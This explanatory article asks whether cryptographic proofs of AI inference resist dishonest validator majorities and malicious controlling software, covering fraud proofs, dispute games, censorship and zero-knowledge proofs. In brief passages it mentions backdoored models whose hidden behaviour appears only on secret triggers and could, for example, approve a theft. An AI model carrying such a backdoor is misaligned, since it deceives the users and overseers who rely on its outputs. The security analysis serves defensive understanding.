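# Does cryptographic verification of AI models hold up against a dishonest majority of validators or a malicious controlling program?

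## The claims being verified and the two adversaries

Cryptographic model verification lets someone who did not run an AI model check that a stated output came from a particular model on a particular input. Large models need so much memory that most people use them through somebody else's server and see only the text that comes back. Llama2-70B, an open model from 2023, takes more than 140 GB, as Haseeb Qureshi noted in *Don’t Trust, Verify* (2024). The server's operator could charge for a premium model and secretly serve a cheaper one, a risk that Lui, Sun and colleagues describe in *SoK* (2024), a survey of AI projects built on blockchains. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also describe fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives ordinary users a biased one.

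Blockchain developers are particularly interested in the problem. A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program on that record that all of them run. Because every computer repeats every step, running a large model in a contract is too expensive. Qureshi put the fee for a single matrix multiplication at GPT-3's scale at about $10 billion, at March 2024 prices. Someone outside the chain therefore has to run the model and report the result. Validators are the nodes that check or vote on results. Their votes often count in proportion to their stake, which is money they have deposited and can lose for misbehaving.

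Some financial projects already build on such reports. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes Qiro, a lending project that runs credit-risk models off the blockchain and posts proofs so that investors can check which model produced a score. The paper also describes a NovaNet demonstration in which a model's output determines whether a software agent authorizes a payment.

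### A model as a function

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units. Each unit holds one number, its activation, and computes it from the units that feed into it:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

Here w_ij is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same from one query to the next. The input x supplies the activations at the start of the network (for a language model, an encoding of the prompt), and the activations at the far end give the output y. Write W for all the weights together and f for the architecture, meaning the layout of units and connections. The basic claim is then:

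y = f_W(x)

For the equals sign to hold, x must include the random seed, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. Computers also round floating-point numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and two graphics processors that add in different orders can get different outputs from the same weights and prompt. A verification scheme must either fix the order of the operations or accept outputs within some tolerance. Many proof systems use whole-number approximations instead of floating-point arithmetic. Allen and colleagues point out that the proven computation can then give a different output from the full-precision model.

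### Commitments, proofs and soundness

A commitment is a short value, such as a hash, that makes any later change to a model's weights detectable. The provider runs the entire weight file through a public function and publishes the result. Changing a single weight changes the result, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that produces the same result.

A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that running a declared architecture f with committed weights W on a stated input x produces a stated output y. The prover produces the proof, and the verifier checks it. Typically the prover publishes the output y, a short proof, and commitments to W and x. The exact statement proved is that some weights and some input exist that match the commitments and satisfy y = f_W(x). Checking the proof takes far less work than running the model, and if the proof is also "zero-knowledge",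 the verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond what the statement implies.

The verifier also needs a verification key, which is public data that specifies the computation a proof must be about. A verifier that uses the wrong key can accept a valid proof about the wrong program.

A proof system is sound if a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. This definition assumes a dishonest prover, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the prover's reputation. Some schemes weaken soundness to gain speed. Anchuri and colleagues cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking a few random paths through the network, but they prove only that the client can detect a server that used a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the intended one. For a server that runs the right model and then alters a single answer, they offer experiments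 in which natural attacks failed, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a proof.

### Five claims about one output

Suppose that a group of people pool their money in a fund that a smart contract holds. A committed model takes each withdrawal request, together with the account records, as its input x and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The contract pays whenever the accepted output is "approve". Someone who calls an approval "verified" could mean any of five things:

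1. The computation is correct: y really is f_W(x) for some weights and input. This fails if the operator types "approve" without running anything.
2. The weights are the committed ones. This fails if the operator runs a smaller, cheaper model instead.
3. The committed model is what its provider says it is. This fails if the provider advertises one model and commits to another.
4. The input and the use of the output are proper. This fails if someone doctors the account records, or if the contract pays out after a refusal.
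5. The model has alignment, the property that it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including on inputs nobody has tested.

A sound proof of inference establishes only that the computation is correct and that it used the committed weights. A provider could advertise a model trained on ten years of fraud cases but commit to a file of weights that gives "approve" for everyone. The hash of that file would be as valid as any other, and every honest run would yield a valid proof.

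If the provider says "this is the open model we released in March", anyone can verify this by comparing hashes, which Allen and colleagues count as a real use of public records. A hash is little help in checking claims about the model's training data or behaviour. Even access to the weights may not be enough, because Allen and colleagues know of no generally effective way to detect a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only on inputs containing a secret trigger.

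Inputs raise a separate problem, since a proof ties y to whatever x the caller supplied, even if x is false. Blockchain projects bring in outside data through services called oracles. A good oracle can show that a weather report came from a named website, but not that the report is correct. Similarly, the fund's records could come from the bank and still be wrong.

Unlike the other four claims, alignment concerns the model's behaviour over all the inputs it might receive, while a proof of inference covers only one. A million proofs would establish a million input-output pairs, but not what the model does on the next request. Allen and colleagues make a related point. They list "Transparent AI=Trustworthy AI" among the misconceptions of their field because a proof that model X produced output Z from input Y does not show that X meets its users' expectations.

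### The two adversaries

A dishonest majority exists when one adversary, or a group acting together, controls more than half of the validators' voting weight. Distributed-computing researchers usually start with a threshold adversary, who can corrupt up to k of n nodes. Decentralized Thoughts' *The threshold adversary* (2019) gives the three typical limits: k < n/3, k < n/2 and k < n. The loosest allows for as few as one honest node, and some authors use "dishonest majority" only for this limit. Where stake determines voting weight, the same limits apply to shares of the stake, so the adversary holds at most, say, 32, 49 or 99 per cent.

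An honest-majority assumption is that more than half of the voting weight, or more than two thirds in some protocols, follows the rules. The two-thirds figure comes from protocols that must tolerate nodes that never answer. If up to k of n nodes are corrupt, such a protocol has to act once n − k nodes have replied. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2k nodes. At most k of the shared nodes are corrupt, so at least n − 3k are honest. With n = 100 and k = 33, the groups have 67 members and share at least 34, of which at least one is honest. Since an honest node won't back two conflicting results, the network cannot accept both. This guarantee fails at k = 34, because every shared node could then be corrupt.

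In the dishonest-majority case, the fund has 100 equally weighted validators, and one adversary controls 70 of them. Those 70 coordinate perfectly and may break any rule, while the other 30 follow the protocol. The adversary may also run the model and act as the prover, but it cannot forge signatures or break hash functions. Its 70 votes are enough for either a simple majority (51) or a two-thirds majority (67). If the contract treats the validators' vote as the model's output, the adversary can approve its own withdrawals and refuse everyone else's.

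A majority of votes does not give attackers control over everything, though. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a page in the Ethereum blockchain's documentation, explains that attackers can reorder or censor transactions, and that with a third of the stake they can stop the chain from finalizing new blocks. They cannot drain other people's accounts, because every node executes the transactions for itself and a transaction without the owner's signature fails. For the fund, then, it matters a great deal whether each node checks y = f_W(x) for itself or the validators vote on it.

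The other adversary is a malicious controlling program. The term "controlling program" covers two quite different pieces of the software around the model.

One adversary is the program that calls the model, chooses its inputs and acts on its outputs. In the fund, this program could leave a fraud warning out of the account records. It could also resubmit a refused request with new random seeds until the model outputs "approve", or pay out despite the refusal. In each case, y = f_W(x) still holds and any proof of it is still valid.

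The other is the software that the validators run. A malicious update there could make every machine that installs it accept invalid proofs. If 70 well-meaning operators run the same corrupted software, the network has 70 corrupted validators, and the software attack has produced a dishonest majority. According to *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, the case for an open network's security must show that the network stays consistent and keeps working unless the adversary's share is too large, and that an attack would cost too much. Corrupted software undermines the cost argument because the adversary gains the votes without buying the stake.

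### Four ways to gain confidence in an output

Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design*, a note from a project that processes transactions outside Ethereum's main chain, defines a trust assumption as the assumption that some party, or some quorum of parties, is honest. One example is that at least seven of ten committee members are. The main ways of gaining confidence in a model's output differ a good deal in whom they ask people to trust:

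| Method | How it works | Honest parties it usually claims to need |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The prover attaches a proof of inference, and the verifier checks it. | No validators, provided that whoever relies on the output checks the proof correctly |
| Dispute | The result stands unless someone presents a fraud proof (evidence, checkable at low cost, that a result already published is wrong) before a deadline. | One watcher |
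| Vote | A re-execution committee, a group of validators, runs the model again and votes on whether the reported output is right. | More than half of the voting weight, or more than two thirds |
| Signed hardware statement | A processor produces an attestation, a signed statement about which code it is running. | No validators, but the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine |

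In March 2024, Qureshi, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, compared proofs, disputes and votes. He estimated that proofs cost at least 1,000 times as much as plain inference and took 1,000 times as long, but he considered them the only option that guaranteed correctness cryptographically. Disputes needed "a single honest watcher who's paying attention", but each watcher had to rerun every query, so ten watchers would push the price above ten times that of inference. Voting was the cheapest and, in his judgement, the least secure. Using three nodes cost three times as much as plain inference. Any node that disagreed with the rest lost stake, so if 70 of 100 validators colluded, the 30 honest ones would be penalised.

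Parts of the comparison are out of date. His three approaches did not include signed hardware statements. Nvidia's H100 processors can produce these for AI workloads, but that mode only became generally available in June 2024. Allen and colleagues report an overhead below 7 per cent for inference on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Proofs have also improved, though less than their advocates hoped. *Beyond Training (2026)*, a taxonomy of governance techniques for models in use, still rates proofs as needing research and development at frontier scale, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such a product.

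The counts in the table also depend on certain conditions. For example, one honest watcher is enough only if the watcher can get a challenge onto the record before the deadline, and 70 validators who control what enters the record may be able to block it.

For any of these arrangements, we can ask whether the adversary can get a false output accepted, whether it can block a true one, and whether a correctly computed output can still do harm. The answers may differ. A proof may stop anyone who checks it from accepting a false approval, yet 70 validators could still keep a genuine approval off the chain indefinitely. A correct output could do harm even if all 100 validators were honest, for example if a backdoored model approved a theft.

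## Fraud proofs when most validators are dishonest

A full node on a blockchain downloads every block and runs every transaction in it. Many people instead use a light client, such as a phone wallet, which downloads only short summaries of the blocks, called headers, and relies on most validators to include only valid transactions. If 70 of 100 validators are dishonest, they can create money out of nothing and a light client can't detect it. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) describes a way for light clients to reject invalid transactions even when most validators are dishonest. The paper is about payments, but schemes for disputing an AI model's output rely on the same kind of evidence and have some of the same limits.

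### How a light client catches an invalid block

The design depends on Merkle roots. A Merkle root is a single hash that commits to a whole list. To produce it, a computer hashes the items in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Anyone who holds the root can check that an item belongs to the list by looking at the hashes along its path to the top, about 20 hashes for a list of a million items.

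Each block header in the design contains one root for the block's data and one for the resulting state, meaning every account's balance. The block's data also includes intermediate state roots, one after every few transactions, so a full node that finds an error can point to one short stretch of the block. Its fraud proof consists of the transactions in that stretch, the account entries they touch, and Merkle proofs that tie both to the header. The light client applies the transactions itself and permanently rejects the block if the result doesn't match the next state root. Otherwise it ignores the fraud proof, so a dishonest full node can't get a good block rejected.

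Fraud proofs are small and quick to check. With ten transactions between roots, a proof is about 14 kilobytes for a quarter-megabyte block and only slightly larger for a one-megabyte block. A laptop checked a proof in 1.5 milliseconds.

The threat model lets the adversary produce any block header and control most of the nodes that take part in consensus. Full nodes may also lie or stay silent. In return, Al-Bassam and colleagues make four assumptions:

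- At least one honest full node is online and willing to produce and distribute fraud proofs.
- Every light client has a connection to at least one honest full node, so the adversary hasn't surrounded it with its own machines.
- Messages between honest nodes arrive within some known maximum delay.
- There are enough honest light clients to reconstruct a block between them.

### Why withheld data defeats a fraud proof

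The last assumption is needed because a full node can't write a fraud proof for a transaction it hasn't seen. A malicious block producer can publish the header and withhold part of the data, and a few missing bytes are enough to hide an invalid transaction.

Complaining about the missing data doesn't help much, because the producer can release it as soon as someone complains, and anyone who looks later will find nothing missing. The producer could also release the invalid transaction much later, which would force the network to undo everything built on that block.

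Al-Bassam and colleagues solve this with an erasure code, which adds redundant pieces to the data so that a subset is enough to recover the whole. For example, two numbers can be treated as points on a straight line. If the producer publishes both points and two more on the same line, any two of the four are enough to recover the rest. The full scheme arranges the block's data in a k × k grid and extends it to 2k × 2k. To make even one piece unrecoverable, the producer must withhold at least (k + 1)² of the 4k² pieces, slightly more than a quarter.

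Each light client then asks for s random pieces and accepts the block only if all of them arrive. For a large grid, the chance that it hits a missing piece is:

1 − (3/4)^s

Three samples catch the producer 58 per cent of the time, and 15 samples almost 99 per cent of the time.

Together, the clients must also sample enough different pieces for honest full nodes to rebuild the block. With k = 64 and ten samples per client, about 2,258 clients give a 99 per cent chance of this. A producer can still fool the earliest clients by answering their requests and then ignoring later ones, unless the network hides which requests come from the same client. So the scheme works without an honest majority of validators, but it needs rather more than one honest participant.

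The same problem comes up with AI models. Someone who wants to dispute an output needs the weights W and the input x to recompute f_W(x). If the provider keeps either private, others can't dispute the output this way, just as they can't dispute a block's transactions when its producer publishes only the header.

### What a majority controls

Al-Bassam and colleagues claim only that their design protects the validity of transactions. A dishonest majority can still reorder or censor them. It can also reverse a recent payment by building a competing chain that omits it, so that a buyer who has already received the goods gets the money back. Even users who run full nodes need an honest majority to prevent this kind of double spending.

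| What the 70 validators attempt | Against a full node | Against a light client that receives fraud proofs | Against a light client that trusts the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder, delay or omit transactions | Works | Works | Works |
| Reverse a recent payment | Works | Works | Works |
| Record a transaction that breaks the rules | Fails | Fails if the four assumptions hold | Works |

The bottom row matters most for verified AI. Suppose the fund's contract accepts an approval only with a valid proof of inference, and then writes "verified" next to the withdrawal request. When a depositor's wallet looks up the entry, it receives a header signed by 70 validators and a Merkle proof that the entry is part of the state they signed. The signatures and the Merkle proof are genuine, so the wallet displays a green tick.

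But the 70 validators could have written "verified" without checking any proof of inference. The Merkle proof shows only that the entry is in the state they signed. A full node would run the contract and discard the block when the check failed. A light client that accepts fraud proofs would also discard the block once an honest node sent it one. The wallet that only counts signatures cannot detect the false entry, however strong the proof system behind the flag is.

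### The Ronin bridge

In March 2022 an attacker stole a large sum from the Ronin bridge, which connected Ethereum to Ronin, the blockchain behind the game Axie Infinity. A bridge lets users lock money in a contract on one blockchain, receive a matching balance on another, and later withdraw the money. Ronin had nine validators, and signatures from any five of them were enough to withdraw money from the bridge.

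According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the attacker used stolen private keys to forge withdrawals on 23 March. Four of the compromised validators belonged to Sky Mavis, the game's developer, and the fifth to the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. The attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. Ronin's later postmortem, *Back to Building*, gives the same date and amounts. Fortune (2022) put the total at around $622 million.

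The signatures were valid, but they showed only that five of the nine keys had signed a withdrawal, not that anyone had a balance on Ronin to withdraw. If the bridge had required proof that each withdrawal followed from valid transactions on Ronin, five keys would not have been enough, because a majority of keys can't make a false calculation correct. A contract that accepts a model's output because a committee has signed it is exposed to the same kind of theft.

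### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A smart contract can't rerun a language model the way a light client can rerun ten payments. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an interactive dispute, a method that Arbitrum and similar projects already used for ordinary transactions. The provider and anyone who challenges its output must each put down a stake. They then narrow their disagreement to one tiny step, which the contract checks.

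The parties treat the model's run as a long list of elementary instructions. S₀ is the computer's state at the start, with the weights and the input in memory, and Sᵢ is its state after i instructions. The parties post only the Merkle root of each state.

Suppose the run takes 2^20 (1,048,576) instructions. The provider posts "approve", an honest challenger gets "refuse", and the provider's version first goes wrong at instruction 700,000. The parties agree on S₀ and disagree about the final state.

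1. The challenger posts its state after instruction 524,288, the halfway point. The provider agrees, so the error must come later.
2. The challenger posts its state after instruction 786,432. The provider disagrees, so the error lies between 524,288 and 786,432.
3. The challenger posts its state after instruction 655,360. The provider agrees, which leaves 131,072 instructions.

Each round halves the range. After 20 rounds, the parties agree on the state after instruction 699,999 and disagree on the state after instruction 700,000. The contract runs only instruction 700,000 to determine who is right. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the size of the computation. A run of about a trillion instructions (2^40) would need 40 rounds.

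The provider can't escape by lying about the midpoints. Each range starts with a state that both parties accept, which is correct because the challenger is honest, and ends with a state they dispute, where the provider's version is false. Whatever the provider answers, the next range has the same two properties. When only one instruction is left, the provider is defending a false result from a correct starting point, so it loses unless someone has replaced the contract that judges the step.

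A single round of halving over elementary instructions would be too slow for a large model. The model also wouldn't fit in memory, because opML's virtual machine can address at most 4 gigabytes and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes about 26. Conway and colleagues therefore begin with larger units, the nodes of the model's computation graph, which both parties can compute at normal speed on graphics processors. They break only the disputed node into instructions.

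*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, uses a different search. A client gives the same job to several providers, and a referee with little computing power resolves any disagreement. To find the training step at which two providers' results first differ, each provider sends a batch of hashes from regular checkpoints. The referee picks the earliest pair that differs, and the providers repeat the process inside that interval, rather than halving the range each time. With 20 checkpoints per level, five levels would cover 2^20 training steps, and each provider would redo less than 6 per cent of its work.

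The referee then finds the first operator, such as a matrix multiplication, that the providers computed differently. For inference, it can start at this stage. The referee doesn't have to recompute the operator if one provider used the wrong operator or an input that doesn't match the earlier hashes. Otherwise, it recomputes that one operator, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed for the whole model.

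If at least one provider is honest, the referee accepts that provider's output. If all are dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts a wrong output from the one that remains. Arun and colleagues left a smart-contract version of the referee to future work, partly because Ethereum's virtual machine has no native floating-point arithmetic.

### Getting identical results

Both systems require honest parties to get the same result down to the last bit. Otherwise the contract could punish an honest party for a rounding difference, and a malicious provider could blame a deliberate change on rounding.

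Conway and colleagues use whole-number approximations and software that imitates floating-point arithmetic identically on every machine, which slightly reduces accuracy. Arun and colleagues keep ordinary floating-point numbers but fix the order of operations. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of products. Their library, RepOps, computes different entries in parallel but always adds the products for each entry in the same order.

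This made inference on a Llama model with about a billion parameters take 58 per cent longer on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 218 per cent longer on the smaller T4. Inference on an 8-billion-parameter model took 98 per cent longer on a larger A100. A cryptographic proof would add far more computation, but the experiments covered only single processors at 32-bit precision. Providers usually serve large models at lower precision and spread them over many processors, so the published results don't establish that the method works for the models most people use.

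### Is one honest challenger enough?

Conway and colleagues argue that any single honest validator can force their system to behave correctly, and they compare this with majority voting. If each of m validators is malicious with probability p, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − p^m, which is 99.9 per cent for ten validators and p = 0.5.

The calculation assumes that each validator's honesty is independent of the others'. That assumption fails if an adversary buys 70 validators or corrupts the software they all run. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own setting and call for providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a point of failure such as a data centre.

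In the fund's case, 30 honest validators can object, but an objection must also reach the contract. Conway and colleagues assume in their security analysis that every verifier can always interact with the contract, and they leave censorship to other countermeasures. That assumption may not hold if the contract is on a chain that the 70 dishonest validators run.

Suppose that validators take turns to produce blocks, chosen at random in proportion to their voting weight. The 70 leave the challenge out of their own blocks but otherwise follow the rules. The chance that the challenge misses 100 blocks in a row is:

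0.7^100 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶

On average, the challenger waits a little over three blocks. Even an adversary with 99 per cent of the weight would have only about a 37 per cent chance of keeping the challenge out for 100 blocks. At one block every 12 seconds, a week has 50,400 blocks, and the chance of keeping the challenge out that long would be 0.99^50,400, or about 10⁻²²⁰, so one honest challenger is enough against this kind of censorship.

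However, a majority can also refuse to build on any block that contains the challenge. When one of the 30 honest validators includes it, the other 70 ignore that block and extend a rival one, and their chain becomes the accepted one. They do this every time, so waiting no longer improves the challenger's odds. The deadline passes and the contract accepts "approve".

Fraud proofs have a serious weakness here, because validators who can keep challenges off the chain can decide which outputs count as correct. The contract accepts any result that nobody has challenged on the chain by the deadline. A full node that recomputes every block would protect the depositor from an invalid transaction, but this payout is valid under the contract's rules, even though the model never produced that output. A contract that requires a zero-knowledge proof before it pays doesn't have this weakness, since blocking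 messages can only stop a payment.

The light clients in Al-Bassam and colleagues' design are also less exposed than a smart contract, which can only act on what the chain records. The clients receive fraud proofs directly from full nodes, outside the chain, so the 70 validators would have to cut a client off from every honest node to keep the evidence from it.

The majority can also let a challenge begin and block a later message. A dispute over 2^20 instructions takes 20 rounds, and a party that fails to respond in time loses, so the 70 validators could make the challenger lose by suppressing its message in round 13. Systems that divide the computation into more pieces per round need fewer messages, but a party that misses one deadline still loses.

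Dishonest validators can also use disputes to delay correct results. In the worst case that Conway and colleagues consider, m − 1 of m verifiers are malicious and start one dispute after another, so the contract accepts the correct output only after m − 1 disputes. If each dispute took a day, 70 dishonest validators could delay a genuine withdrawal for ten weeks. Each would forfeit its stake, which may or may not deter them.

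This depends on where the contract runs. If the 100 validators only run an AI network and the contract is on Ethereum, the 70 dishonest ones can't suppress transactions there. The adversary would also need to control Ethereum's validators, which should cost far more. One honest challenger is then enough to prove fraud, as long as the majority of Ethereum's validators doesn't censor the challenge.

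*AZR* (Virani, 2026), a proposed system for checking AI outputs on Ethereum, lets the sender of a dispute message force its inclusion through Ethereum if the AI network's operators delay it. The threat model assumes that Ethereum will eventually include the message, so forced inclusion helps against a dishonest majority in the AI network but not in Ethereum itself. The provider also wins a dispute if the challenger fails to respond. This rule protects honest providers from challengers who waste their time, but it rewards a dishonest provider whose allies can censor the challenger.

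### Who will bother to check?

Even when nobody censors challenges, a challenger has to pay to rerun the model. Conway and colleagues analyse this as a game between a provider and a validator. Rerunning the model costs C. A provider gains B if it gets away with a false output and loses its stake S if it is caught. A validator earns R for catching a false output and loses L if one gets through.

Checking wastes money if the provider never cheats, but the provider profits from cheating if nobody checks. In equilibrium, the provider cheats with probability C/(R + L) and the validator checks with probability (B + C)/(B + S). With C at a tenth of a cent and R + L at $1, one output in a thousand would be false. Larger rewards reduce this rate, but never to zero. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) cites earlier research that found the same pattern in most existing decentralized systems.

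Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge" to make validators do the work. The provider first publishes only a hash of its address and the output. Each validator combines its own address with the output that it has calculated and hashes them. If the result is below some threshold, it must respond. A validator that hasn't run the model can't know whether it has to respond, and it pays a penalty G if it should have done so and didn't. Checking becomes the better choice for any rational validator when:

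p · G > C

Here p is the chance of having to respond. If C is $0.001 and p is 0.1 per cent, the penalty has to be slightly more than $1. The paper's estimate of the mechanism's cost is $0.002 per request, which is low in absolute terms but twice its estimate for the inference itself.

The attention challenge gives lazy validators a reason to check, but it isn't much use against 70 validators working for the adversary. The contract uses the output it finally accepted to determine who should have responded. If the majority has forced through a false output, honest validators could therefore lose money for not responding to a result they had correctly rejected.

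Zhang and Wang propose that the protocol itself select some outputs at random for a second node to recompute. They calculate that honesty is the only equilibrium if the probability of a check exceeds C/((1 − r)(R + S)), where C is the cost of computing a result, r the share of nodes that can collude, R the reward for an honest result and S the penalty for a false one. If R + S is 100 times C and r is 70 per cent, checking 3.4 per cent of outputs would be enough. But when two nodes disagree, all the nodes vote, and two thirds of them decide which result is correct. An adversary with 70 per cent of the nodes would win that vote, so the calculation fails.

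*SAKSHI* (Bhat, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a pool of paid challengers who must prove that they are doing their job or lose their stake. This deals with laziness, but censorship can still deter diligent challengers. In Virani's model, a rational challenger joins a dispute only if the chance of winning, multiplied by the provider's bond, exceeds the cost. With a $1,000 bond and $200 in costs, the challenger needs a better than 20 per cent chance of winning. If a majority has already suppressed a few challenges, other challengers may reasonably put their chances below that and stop trying. Virani lists groups that bribe challengers or delay their responses among the unsolved problems.

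*Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on a rival system, reports that an AI service run by ORA Protocol had processed millions of inferences without a successful attack. This is encouraging about everyday use but weak evidence about a dishonest majority, since nobody with that much control may have tried to attack it.

### Long windows and social recovery

A common defence is to give challengers plenty of time. *Fortytwo* describes a challenge period of seven days as typical, but too slow for most applications, which need an answer they can rely on immediately. If the adversary merely omits challenges from its own blocks, a week is far longer than challengers need, by the calculation above. The extra time is mainly useful for noticing more aggressive censorship and organising a response.

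Fraud proofs still need someone to be looking for fraud. Ronin discovered the theft on 29 March, six days after it happened, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. That warning might never have come during a seven-day challenge window. The user presumably couldn't withdraw because the money had already gone, and it would still have been there if the forged withdrawals had been waiting for the window to close.

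If people do notice, their last resort is social recovery, in which the people who run nodes, exchanges and wallets agree outside the protocol to abandon the majority's chain and follow one that includes the challenge. They may also remove the attackers' stake. The 70 validators can't outvote this decision because it isn't made on their chain. In a sense, this replaces trust in the validators with trust that enough people will recognise the censorship, agree on what to do and act before the deadline.

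Ethereum has many independent users who might do this, but a small AI network whose nodes all depend on one company's software may not. Even a successful recovery can restore only what the chain records. The new chain can leave out a payment the fund made in the chain's own currency, but it can't reverse a bank transfer sent in response to the false approval.

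## Zero-knowledge proofs of a language model's output

Blocking messages can't get a false output through when a proof of inference is required, because the proof has to arrive before anyone accepts the output. Blocking can work against a fraud proof, which has to arrive in time to stop a false output.

### From a model to equations

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs for replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Other systems follow broadly the same steps.

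The provider first commits to the weights. In Sable, it adds redundancy to them with an erasure code, arranges the result in Merkle trees and publishes a hash that covers all the trees. It does this once per model. In each later proof, it reveals the values at a few positions and shows that they match the commitment.

The provider then replaces the model's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic. Sable rounds each weight to an integer between −127 and 127 and records a scale for each group of weights. The proof uses a finite field, which here means the integers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p. Any result of p or more wraps around to the start. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion.

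Wrapping can let a prover change the computation while still satisfying every equation. For example, 2x = 7 has no whole-number solution, but if p were 101, x = 54 would satisfy it in the field because 108 wraps around to 7. Solberg therefore limits the size of every number. The longest sums in the model's linear layers, for instance, stay below 2^29, safely under p.

The integer model and the original had the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at 86.3 per cent of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. One different token can change the rest of a reply, so a provider that wants to prove its replies has to serve the integer version. The loss of quality may be small, since integer versions of two related models from the Qwen3 family scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

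### Checking a matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that checking a matrix product is much easier than computing it. To check a claim that AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr.

Take p = 101 and write each matrix as a list of rows:

A = ((1, 2), (3, 4)) and B = ((5, 6), (7, 8))

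The true product is ((19, 22), (43, 50)). A cheating prover claims that C = ((19, 22), (43, 51)), and the verifier happens to pick r = (2, 5):

Br = (40, 54)

A(Br) = (148, 336), which wraps around to (47, 33)

Cr = (148, 341), which wraps around to (47, 38)

The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects the claim.

To find the chance of missing an error, let D = AB − C. The test passes only if Dr = 0. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, only one of the p possible values of r_j makes row i of Dr zero. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1/p. In the example, the cheat works only if the second entry of r is 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. With Sable's prime, the bound for one test would be about 1 in 2.1 billion, and k independent tests would reduce it to 1/p^k.

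Qwen2.5-32B has a width of 5,120. Multiplying two square matrices with that many rows in the ordinary way takes about 134 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 79 million.

The prover must fix C before it learns r. If it knew in advance that r would be (2, 5), it could claim that C = ((19, 22), (48, 48)). Two entries are wrong, but their errors cancel in Cr, which is still (148, 336), as the verifier expects.

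The verifier in this example also needs A and B, whereas a user usually has neither the weights nor the model's intermediate activations. Sable and many other systems therefore use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover establish the value of a long sum without sending its terms. Each entry of a matrix product is such a sum. The prover writes the terms as values of a polynomial g and claims that they add up to c when each variable takes the values 0 and 1:

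Σ g(x₁, …, x_n) = c

1. The prover adds up the terms but leaves x₁ as a variable, which gives a polynomial s₁(X). It sends s₁ to the verifier.
2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = c and picks a random field element r₁.
3. The prover now has to show that the terms add up to s₁(r₁) when x₁ = r₁. This sum has half as many terms.

After n rounds, the only remaining claim is about the value of g at a single random point, and the verifier checks it against the commitments. If c is wrong, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so in each round the false claim becomes a true one with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field from which the random elements are drawn. Over all rounds, the prover's chance of cheating successfully is at most nd/|F|. A sum of 8,192 products takes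 13 rounds with d = 2. Solberg draws the random elements from a larger field with about 2^124 elements, so the bound is about 10⁻³⁶.

The provider also has to show that each layer's input is the previous layer's output. Sable turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about its input, working backwards from the reply to the prompt. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) instead proves each layer separately and commits to the activations between layers. The verifier checks that adjacent proofs use the same commitment, because otherwise a provider could splice together layers from runs on different prompts.

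### Looking up the other functions

Between matrix multiplications, a model applies functions such as exponentials and square roots, which are awkward to write as field equations. The designers compute these functions in advance and publish a table of permitted input–output pairs. The prover then shows that every pair it used is in the table. NanoZK's tables have 65,536 entries each.

In LogUp, the method Sable uses, the prover encodes each pair as a single number. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the pairs it used, v runs over the table, and m(v) is the number of times that pair v occurred, the verifier tests this equation at a random point Z:

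Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

A pair that isn't in the table adds a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can match. This check works only if there are fewer than p lookups, because a prover that used the same false pair exactly p times would add p/(Z − a) to the left side, which is zero in the field. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups, roughly 50 times p, so Solberg splits them into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups, and proves each group's total separately.

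### Replacing the verifier's random numbers with a hash

The protocol so far needs a verifier who stays online to send random numbers. The Fiat-Shamir transform removes this requirement. The prover hashes the statement and everything it has already sent, and uses the result in place of the verifier's random number. A cheating prover can't easily learn r before choosing a matching C, because any change to C changes the hash and therefore r. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the complete proof.

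The prover can still make many attempts in private and publish only one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, the chance that at least one of Q attempts succeeds is at most Qε. Solberg calculates an ε of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, including the effect of a computational puzzle that adds computation to each attempt. An attacker who made 2⁶⁰ attempts would have at most about a 1 in 9 trillion chance of succeeding. The calculation treats the hash as a perfectly random function, but no real hash is perfectly random.

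### What 70 hostile validators can do

Suppose a depositor in the fund has the right verification key and checks a proof on her own laptop. Soundness applies to every prover with realistic computing power, including a provider that conspires with 70 or even all 100 validators. The check doesn't use the validators' votes or stake, so the depositor doesn't need a single honest validator to rule out a false output.

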